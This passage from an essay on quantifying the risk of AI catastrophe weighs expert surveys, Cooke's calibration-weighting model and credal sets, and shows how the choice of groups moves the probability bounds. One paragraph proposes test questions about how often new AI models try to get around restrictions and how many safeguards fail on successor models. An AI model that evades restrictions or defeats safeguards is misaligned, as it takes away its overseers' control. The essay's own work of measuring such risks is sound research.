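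They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem, because it provides almost no evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the 1% floor affects only one forecast in a hundred. They calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

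Those enormous numbers come partly from having the two people forecast different events, so that luck affects them differently. If they forecast the same events, far fewer are needed. Write ε for the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will report, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts needed is roughly

- 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, for different events of all kinds
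- 11/ε², or 110,000, for the same events of all kinds
- 11/ε, or 1,100, for the same events if all have true probabilities below ε

So a test with about a thousand rare events could expose someone who habitually overstates small risks, though it would take a lot of work. The lack of similar events is the stronger part of their argument, because a thousand questions about floods and bank failures would show who handles small probabilities well, but not who understands AI.

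Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. The second point fits the evidence poorly, since superforecasters gave some of the lowest estimates. They add that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer estimates from forecasting experts to those from AI experts, because specialists have done worse in past studies. The XPT results published a year later don't support this preference, at least for AI.

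Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. For catastrophe, they recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject it.

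Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for events like this are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, so this is another opinion from someone with a stake. But a government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and its decision will make sense only for some levels of risk. Stating a probability at least lets others see and dispute the assumption behind that decision.

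### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An analyst can test experts instead of choosing them by their credentials. The mathematician Roger Cooke described one method, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer calibration questions whose answers they don't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each quantity, they give three numbers: one they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance.

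These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find the truth in the lowest range about once, in each of the two middle ranges about nine times, and in the highest range about once. To measure how far an expert is from this, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each range, and p is the share expected there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

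Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, often 0.05, get no weight.

Suppose three invented experts take the test and then estimate the chance of AI catastrophe.

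| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 53% | 0.5% |
| Ben | 4, 7, 6, 3 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0% | 25% |
| Chloe | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 47% | 5% |

Ben is the most precise of the three, but the truth fell outside his low and high numbers on 7 of the 20 questions, when about 2 would be expected. His D is 9.3, which a perfectly calibrated expert would reach or exceed only about 3% of the time, so he gets no weight. Ada's calibration and information scores multiply to 0.78 and Chloe's to 0.68, which gives them 53% and 47% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.53 × 0.5% + 0.47 × 5%, or about 2.6%. A simple average of all three estimates would be 10.2%. If Ada and Ben had swapped scores, the combined estimate would be about 16%.

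Such a large effect is justified only if the calibration questions test the judgment that the final question needs. For AI catastrophe, they would have to cover the steps between a capable system and serious harm. An analyst could ask in what share of test runs a new model will try to get around a restriction, or how many of the safeguards that worked on one model will fail on its successor. The analyst could also ask how long outsiders will take to reproduce a dangerous capability after a lab first finds it, or how much damage AI incidents will cause next year. The set would also need many questions about rare events, to show who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

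Even good questions of this kind are about events much less severe than a catastrophe, and whoever writes them can affect the result by choosing the topics. A test using the XPT's questions on AI benchmarks would probably give more weight to the experts, whose median for extinction was 3%, while one using its questions on carbon capture and hydrogen would probably give more weight to the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%.

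## How each sampling choice moves the bounds of a credal set

Cooke's method produces a single number that depends on the test questions. An analyst who can't justify one set of questions over another can keep both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% in a credal set and report its lower and upper probabilities. The analyst then doesn't have to weigh the groups against each other, but still has to decide which groups to include, and adding one group can make the upper probability five times as high.

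### Building the set

The analyst starts by fixing the event and the deadline, because estimates of different events, or with different deadlines, don't belong in one set. LEAP's experts gave a median of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 and 5% for the same event by 2100, so the deadline alone can change an estimate by a factor of about 17.

Next, the analyst chooses the groups. A reasonable list has one group for each kind of expertise that might deserve trust, such as technical knowledge, a forecasting record or long study of the risk.

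The median is the usual choice of figure to represent each group, but the mean can be very different. When the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked conference authors about the next 100 years, their median answer was 5%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their mean as 14.4%.

If people may have ignored a survey because of their opinions, the analyst replaces the surveyed group's estimate with an interval. For example, if a group's published median is 5% but its true median could plausibly be as low as 3%, the group contributes every probability from 3% to 5% to the credal set.

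Finally, the analyst combines the groups' figures. One way is to take the interval from the lowest figure to the highest. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example: if one person thinks something is 20% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, their joint opinion is the interval from 20% to 40%. Another way is to take every possible weighted average of the groups' figures.

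For a single event, both methods give the same bounds. Suppose the groups' probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on are never negative and add up to 1. Then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ≥ (w₁ + w₂ + …) × smallest p = smallest p

A weighted average of the groups' probabilities cannot be below the smallest or above the largest. It equals one of these limits when the group with that probability gets all the weight. If the groups contribute intervals, the lower probability is the lowest endpoint of any interval and the upper probability is the highest.

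### Ranges from the published figures

The XPT's four medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for nuclear and biological experts, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. These medians give a credal set from 0.38% to 4.75%. Two other groups estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their medians give a set from 5% (conference authors, within 100 years) to 25% (the February 2026 summit, before 2100). Merging all six groups gives a set from 0.38% to 25%.

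| Event | Groups | Lower | Upper | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All four XPT groups | 0.38% | 4.75% | 12.5 |
| Extinction | Without superforecasters | 2% | 4.75% | 2.4 |
| Extinction | Without general experts | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction | Without AI experts | 0.38% | 4.75% | 12.5 |
| Extinction | Without nuclear and biological experts | 0.38% | 4.75% | 12.5 |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Conference authors and summit | 5% | 25% | 5 |
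| Mixed | All six groups | 0.38% | 25% | 66 |
| Mixed | Without conference authors | 0.38% | 25% | 66 |
| Mixed | Without superforecasters | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Mixed | Without summit | 0.38% | 5% | 13 |
| Mixed | Without superforecasters or summit | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

The medians of 88 superforecasters and 59 summit attendees set the bounds of the merged set. Removing the 655 conference authors who answered the dated question doesn't change either bound, because their median lies between the other two. In an average that counted every person equally, the conference authors would have far more influence as a group than either of the other groups.

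Part of the 66-fold range comes from comparing the superforecasters' median for extinction (0.38%) with the summit's median for extinction or disempowerment (25%). A consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than the broader event, so the summit's median for extinction alone could be anything up to 25%. If it were 10%, the credal set for extinction would run from 0.38% to 10%, a 26-fold range. Similarly, the superforecasters' median for the broader event could be well above 0.38%.

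The summit's question also didn't specify AI as the cause. In its mid-2026 survey of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each expert's estimate for AI with their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of the risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Applying those shares to the summit's 25% gives about 17% and 8%. Many of the attendees work on AI safety, so they would probably attribute more of the risk to AI than the surveyed experts did.

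An estimate of a different event can still help bound the set if one event includes the other. Human extinction would almost certainly involve the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a few years, so the LEAP experts' median for extinction by 2100 should be no higher than their 5% estimate for that less severe catastrophe. Adding these experts to the extinction set could therefore raise its upper bound from 4.75% to 5% at most, but it could reduce the lower bound by an unknown amount.

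### Adding and splitting groups

Adding a group can widen the set but never narrow it, because a new figure either falls inside the existing range or extends it. This is odd for a summary of evidence, since people usually seek another opinion hoping to become less uncertain. To narrow the set, the analyst needs a reason to exclude a group, or the groups have to revise their estimates.

Splitting a group can also widen the set. The median of a whole group lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, so replacing the group with its parts cannot narrow the range. The top-scoring fifth of the XPT's superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all of them. Counting that fifth as a separate group would lower the bottom of the extinction set to less than a quarter of its former value, without any new forecasts.

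The upper bound can move in the same way. The median answer to the second question in Bensinger's 2021 survey was 30% overall but 70% among respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. From the same 44 answers, an analyst would get an upper bound of 30% by treating the field as one group, or at least 70% by treating each workplace as a group.

### Which errors move which bound

Nonresponse in one group changes the bounds only if that group's median is a bound, or would become one after correction. With superforecasters in the merged set, the conference authors' median can fall from 5% to 4%, or even to 1%, without changing either bound. It would change the lower bound only if it fell below 0.38%.

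How much selection that would take depends on how many respondents gave very low answers. Let b be the share of respondents who answered below 5%, and a the share who answered below 0.38%. Suppose everyone below 5% was equally likely to respond, and everyone else was k times as likely. Each low answer then stands for k times as many people as each high one, and the median for the whole population falls below 0.38% when

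k × a > ½(k × b + 1 − b), or k > (1 − b) / (2a − b)

On the survey's long-run question, b was about 42%. If a was 36%, k would need to be about 1.9. If a was 30%, k would need to be more than about 3.2, which is higher than the ratio of 3 that Christiano found implausible. If a was below 21%, no value of k would be enough. Anyone can find the real value of a from the public, anonymized answers. The share may be a little different for the question about the next 100 years.

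The same survey error can matter much more in a set that excludes superforecasters. In the set for extinction or disempowerment, the conference authors' median of 5% is the lower bound, so any downward correction to it lowers the bound by the same amount. If the corrected median were 2%, the set would run from 2% to 25%, and the ratio of its upper to lower bound would grow from 5 to 12.5. Nonresponse is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the published range of such a set.

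Nonresponse could also have made the conference authors' median too low, but correcting it to 10% would not change either bound of the merged set.

Selection among safety researchers mainly affects the upper probability. If the summit attracted people because they were already worried, a correction would lower its 25% median. The upper probability would fall with it, but no lower than the next-highest median, the conference authors' 5%. If the organizers instead failed to invite some of the most worried people, as the commenter who named the missing schools of thought might suspect, a correction would raise the upper probability.

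The superforecasters' median is the lower probability, and nonresponse hardly affects it, since 88 of the 89 gave a forecast. It depends much more on who counts as a skilled forecaster. If an analyst replaced the superforecasters with Samotsvety, whose forecast for a takeover by misaligned AI is 25%, the merged set's lower probability would rise to 2%, the next-lowest median, which comes from the nuclear and biological experts.

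Chance affects both bounds, especially when the groups are small. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for the XPT's medians, which run from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 1.9% to 14% for the 15 general experts. Using the ends of these intervals instead of the medians widens the extinction set from 0.38%–4.75% to 0.10%–14%, so the upper bound is 140 times the lower bound instead of 12.5 times. If an analyst keeps adding small groups, some will have extreme medians by chance, even if all the groups come from the same population.

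An error that all the groups share shifts both bounds together, and readers cannot detect it from the width of the set. If everyone is anchored on the same few published estimates, the groups may agree closely, and the resulting narrow set could easily exclude the probability that the evidence supports.

### Medians or individual answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each probability function is one member's opinion. To apply this to AI catastrophe, the analyst has to decide whether each member is a group or an individual.

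Building the set from individual answers instead of group medians makes it much wider. In the XPT, the 5th and 95th percentiles of nonzero answers were about 0.0001% and 37%, which differ by a factor of roughly 400,000, whereas the highest group median was only 12.5 times the lowest. The percentile range still excludes the lowest and highest 5% of nonzero answers, the highest of which was about 92%.

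Conference authors disagree just as widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The bank software engineer's estimate of one in a thousand falls within that range, so including it would not move the bounds.

If one member of the committee answers exactly zero, the lower probability stays at zero however alarming the evidence becomes. People normally revise a probability by multiplying its odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times any finite number is zero. Seven of the 163 people who made this forecast in the XPT answered zero, and most of them probably meant "extremely small". It seems reasonable to leave those answers out or replace them with a tiny positive number, but if they are replaced, the chosen number sets the lower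 probability. With the zeros included, the 5th percentile would fall among the smallest nonzero answers, the lowest of which was about one in 100 billion.

Using group medians avoids these problems by ignoring disagreement within each group. That is reasonable if the analyst is mainly unsure which kind of expertise to trust, and thinks each group's median fairly summarizes what that expertise supports. It is harder to defend if a few people in a group understand something their colleagues have missed. Using individual answers keeps those people's opinions, but also keeps typing errors, careless guesses and answers meant to make a point.

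Extreme answers affect means more than medians, but don't set the bounds alone. The mean is 14.4% for conference authors and 34% for the summit, and these are the bounds of the set for extinction or disempowerment. Summarizing the same answers by means instead of medians almost triples the lower probability, which is a larger change than most plausible corrections for nonresponse would make.

### Ways to narrow the set

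Trimming, which discards the highest and lowest figures, is the simplest way to narrow a set. Removing one group from each end of the merged set leaves 2% to 5%. But this discards the superforecasters, who have the best forecasting record, and the summit attendees, who have studied the risk longest. These are also the groups whose disagreement the analyst most needs to explain. Trimming is easier to defend for individual answers, where the extremes are more likely to be mistakes.

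Trimming also makes the number of groups matter again. If someone invited another group of skeptical forecasters who gave 0.3%, trimming would remove that estimate and make the superforecasters' 0.38% the lower bound again.

Another method gives every group a minimum weight. If each of n groups must get a weight of at least m, the remaining weight, 1 − nm, can go to any of them. The lowest possible average is then

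m × (sum of all the figures) + (1 − nm) × smallest figure

and the highest has the largest figure in place of the smallest. The six medians add up to 40.13%. With a minimum weight of 10% each, the lower probability is 4.013% + 0.4 × 0.38%, or about 4.2%, and the upper is 4.013% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 14%.

Requiring at least 10% of the weight on each group raises the lower probability elevenfold but cuts the upper by less than half, because ordinary averages give large figures much more influence than small ones. Geometric averages, which Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss, reduce that influence. Weighted geometric averages of the groups' odds, with the same 10% minimum, give a set from about 1.4% to 8%. When the weights are unrestricted, both kinds of average give the original 0.38% to 25%, so the type of average matters only if the analyst restricts the weights.

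The analyst can instead discount one group for selection. In the earlier model of how people enter the safety field, a person's chance of entering was proportional to their estimate. Weighting each answer by one divided by the estimate undoes that selection, so someone who says 50% counts a tenth as much as someone who says 5%. The summit's organizers published the quartiles of the answers. If the answers were spread evenly within each quarter, this weighting would lower the median from 25% to about 13%. If the same selection happened twice, first when people entered the field and again when the organizers chose whom to invite, correcting for both would lower the median to about 8%.

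No such weighting can take the median below 5%, which was the lowest answer at the summit. The method can give more weight to the least worried attendees, but it can't recover the opinions of people who would have said 0.1% but didn't attend. It also assumes that selection explains all of the attendees' extra concern. If some of them became worried by learning about the risk, the discount discards part of what they learned.

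| Method, applied to the six merged medians | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.38% | 25% |
| Remove the highest and lowest | 2% | 5% |
| At least 10% weight each, ordinary average | 4.2% | 14% |
| At least 10% weight each, geometric average of odds | 1.4% | 8% |
| Discount the summit once for selection | 0.38% | 13% |

These figures still mix two events, so they are useful only for comparing the methods. The methods give very different figures. Someone who wanted to report a lower probability above 4% could choose the minimum-weight method, and someone who wanted an upper probability of 5% could choose trimming. An analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing its effect on the numbers.

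An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one credal set can report several nested sets, with more confidence in each wider one. The innermost might run from 2% to 5%, the next from 0.38% to 25%, and the widest from 0.0001% to 37%, which covers most individual XPT answers. This includes the extreme estimates without letting them determine the only range readers see.

It is hard to decide which of the nested sets to use. The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that people should demand more confidence when more is at stake, and so use a wider set for more important decisions. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the innermost set. The stakes in a decision about human extinction are so high that the rule would usually call for the widest set, which gives very little guidance.

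### Why keep a set instead of an average

Isaac Levi, the philosopher who named credal sets, argued that people who disagree should suspend judgment between their opinions while they look for evidence that could settle the matter. Averaging instead replaces their opinions with a single number. The average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the summit's 25% is about 12.7%, which is as precise as either estimate but far from both groups' medians. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, also question the assumption that a group's opinion must be a single precise probability.

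The statistician Peter Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. If a ticket pays $100 when the dam in the earlier example fails, a manager whose probabilities run from 1% to 20% would buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $20. At prices in between, the manager could reasonably refuse to do either. Someone with a single probability of 8.3% would have to buy at $8.20 and sell at $8.40, which seems far too exact when the geologists' estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

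Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, add that averaging experts' probabilities can lose a judgment the experts share. In their example, one meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain in Riga tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin lands heads, while another gives 55% and 60%. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Their averages are 47.5% for rain and 40% for heads, so if the two events were still unrelated, the chance of both would be 47.5% × 40% = 19%. But the meteorologists' own figures for both events happening are 8% and 33%, which average 20.5%.

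Under the averaged opinion, rain is therefore slightly more likely if the coin lands heads, about 51% instead of 47.5%. Elkin and Wheeler point out that anyone who adopted this opinion should be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which is absurd. If the meteorologists adopted the average but still treated the coin as irrelevant, a gambler could sell them bets on which they should expect to lose money.

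The same problem arises with catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 0.4% chance and a huge volcanic eruption a 1% chance, while another gives them 25% and 5%. Averaging their probability distributions gives AI catastrophe a 12.7% chance overall but about a 21% chance if the volcano erupts, even though both forecasters think the two events are unrelated.

Someone could defend that jump on the grounds that the eruption is evidence that the second forecaster judges dangers better, which is a reason to take their view of AI more seriously. But averaging treats the forecasters as if one of them were right about everything, so success with volcanoes counts fully towards a forecaster's credibility on AI. The XPT's mixed results on AI progress and carbon capture suggest that being right about one subject is a poor guide to being right about another. Elkin and Wheeler acknowledge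 that other philosophers consider the loss of agreement unimportant, and it may be unimportant for a report on AI catastrophe alone.

A set containing only the two forecasters' opinions avoids the problem, because the volcano is irrelevant under each opinion. The set of all weighted averages of those opinions has the same bounds for AI catastrophe but does not avoid the problem, so the choice between the two sets matters once the analyst considers a second event.

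Including weighted averages of the experts' estimates in the set can also affect which decisions seem reasonable. Suppose the manager could pay $5 million for a full repair that prevents the dam's $100 million failure, or $1 million for a partial repair that halves the chance of it. The partial repair has the lowest expected cost if the chance of failure is between 2% and 8%. If one geologist says 1% and another says 20%, the first estimate favors no repair and the second favors a full one, so neither favors the partial repair. Adding the weighted averages, some of which fall between 2% and 8%, makes the partial repair reasonable too. Levi included the averages, and a manager looking for a compromise may well agree with him.

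### Who belongs in the set

The main objection to using credal sets here is that the bounds depend on an arbitrary list of members. For example, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median probability between 40% and 60% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the talk. Adding that audience to the conference authors and the summit would raise the upper probability from 25% to about 50%. Using the audience's answers from after the talk would raise it to 70%.

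Including people who have volunteered estimates makes the credal set so wide that it is almost useless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), although definitions of the event vary. Removing Yampolskiy lowers the upper bound only to Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95%, and removing Yudkowsky as well lowers it to Dan Hendrycks's estimate of over 80%.

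Like the bounds of a credal set, an average depends on which members are included, but it also depends on how many there are and how they are weighted. Kauk put the AI Impacts survey's general question to 241 language models, whose answers had a mean of 10.2% and a median of 10%. The models' explanations often referred to surveys and experts, so they were probably repeating human estimates to some extent. Pooling them with the 59 summit attendees and counting every answer equally would lower the mean from 34% to about 15%. Adding the models as a group to the credal set for extinction or disempowerment would leave its bounds at 5% and 25%. The bounds are therefore much less sensitive to large numbers of near-copies than an average is.

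A credal set is vulnerable to small, extreme groups because fifteen people can set a bound as easily as 2,778 can. Its width also depends on how alike its members are. The middle 90% of the language models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the conference authors', but this may only reflect shared training texts.

Some philosophical arguments for credal sets avoid the membership problem by assuming that everyone involved is an epistemic peer, with the same evidence and equal skill at judging it. Elkin and Wheeler's first principle is that the resolution of a disagreement between peers should stay within the range of their opinions. They also recognize that when nine peers agree and a tenth doesn't, the tenth may be wrong.

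Safety researchers, conference authors and superforecasters aren't peers in this sense, because they have different knowledge and skills. The closest evidence of equality is the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. That is a fair reason to keep both groups, but it isn't evidence about the people at the summit.

A better rule is to admit groups for reasons that don't depend on their estimates, and to write those reasons down before looking at the estimates. The analyst can then ask whether a group would still be admitted if its estimate had been ten times lower or higher. This rules out the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which the institute chose for their opposing views. It also rules out the Harvard audience, whose members were included only because they came to the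 talk.

The rule doesn't settle whether to include safety researchers, because an analyst can't fully separate what they learned by studying the risk from the worry that may have led them to study it. Leaving out the summit respondents would cut the merged set's upper probability from 25% to 5%, but keeping them would let 59 self-selected people set that upper bound. Until someone measures how much of safety researchers' concern comes from learning and how much from selection, the analyst should publish the bounds with and without them.
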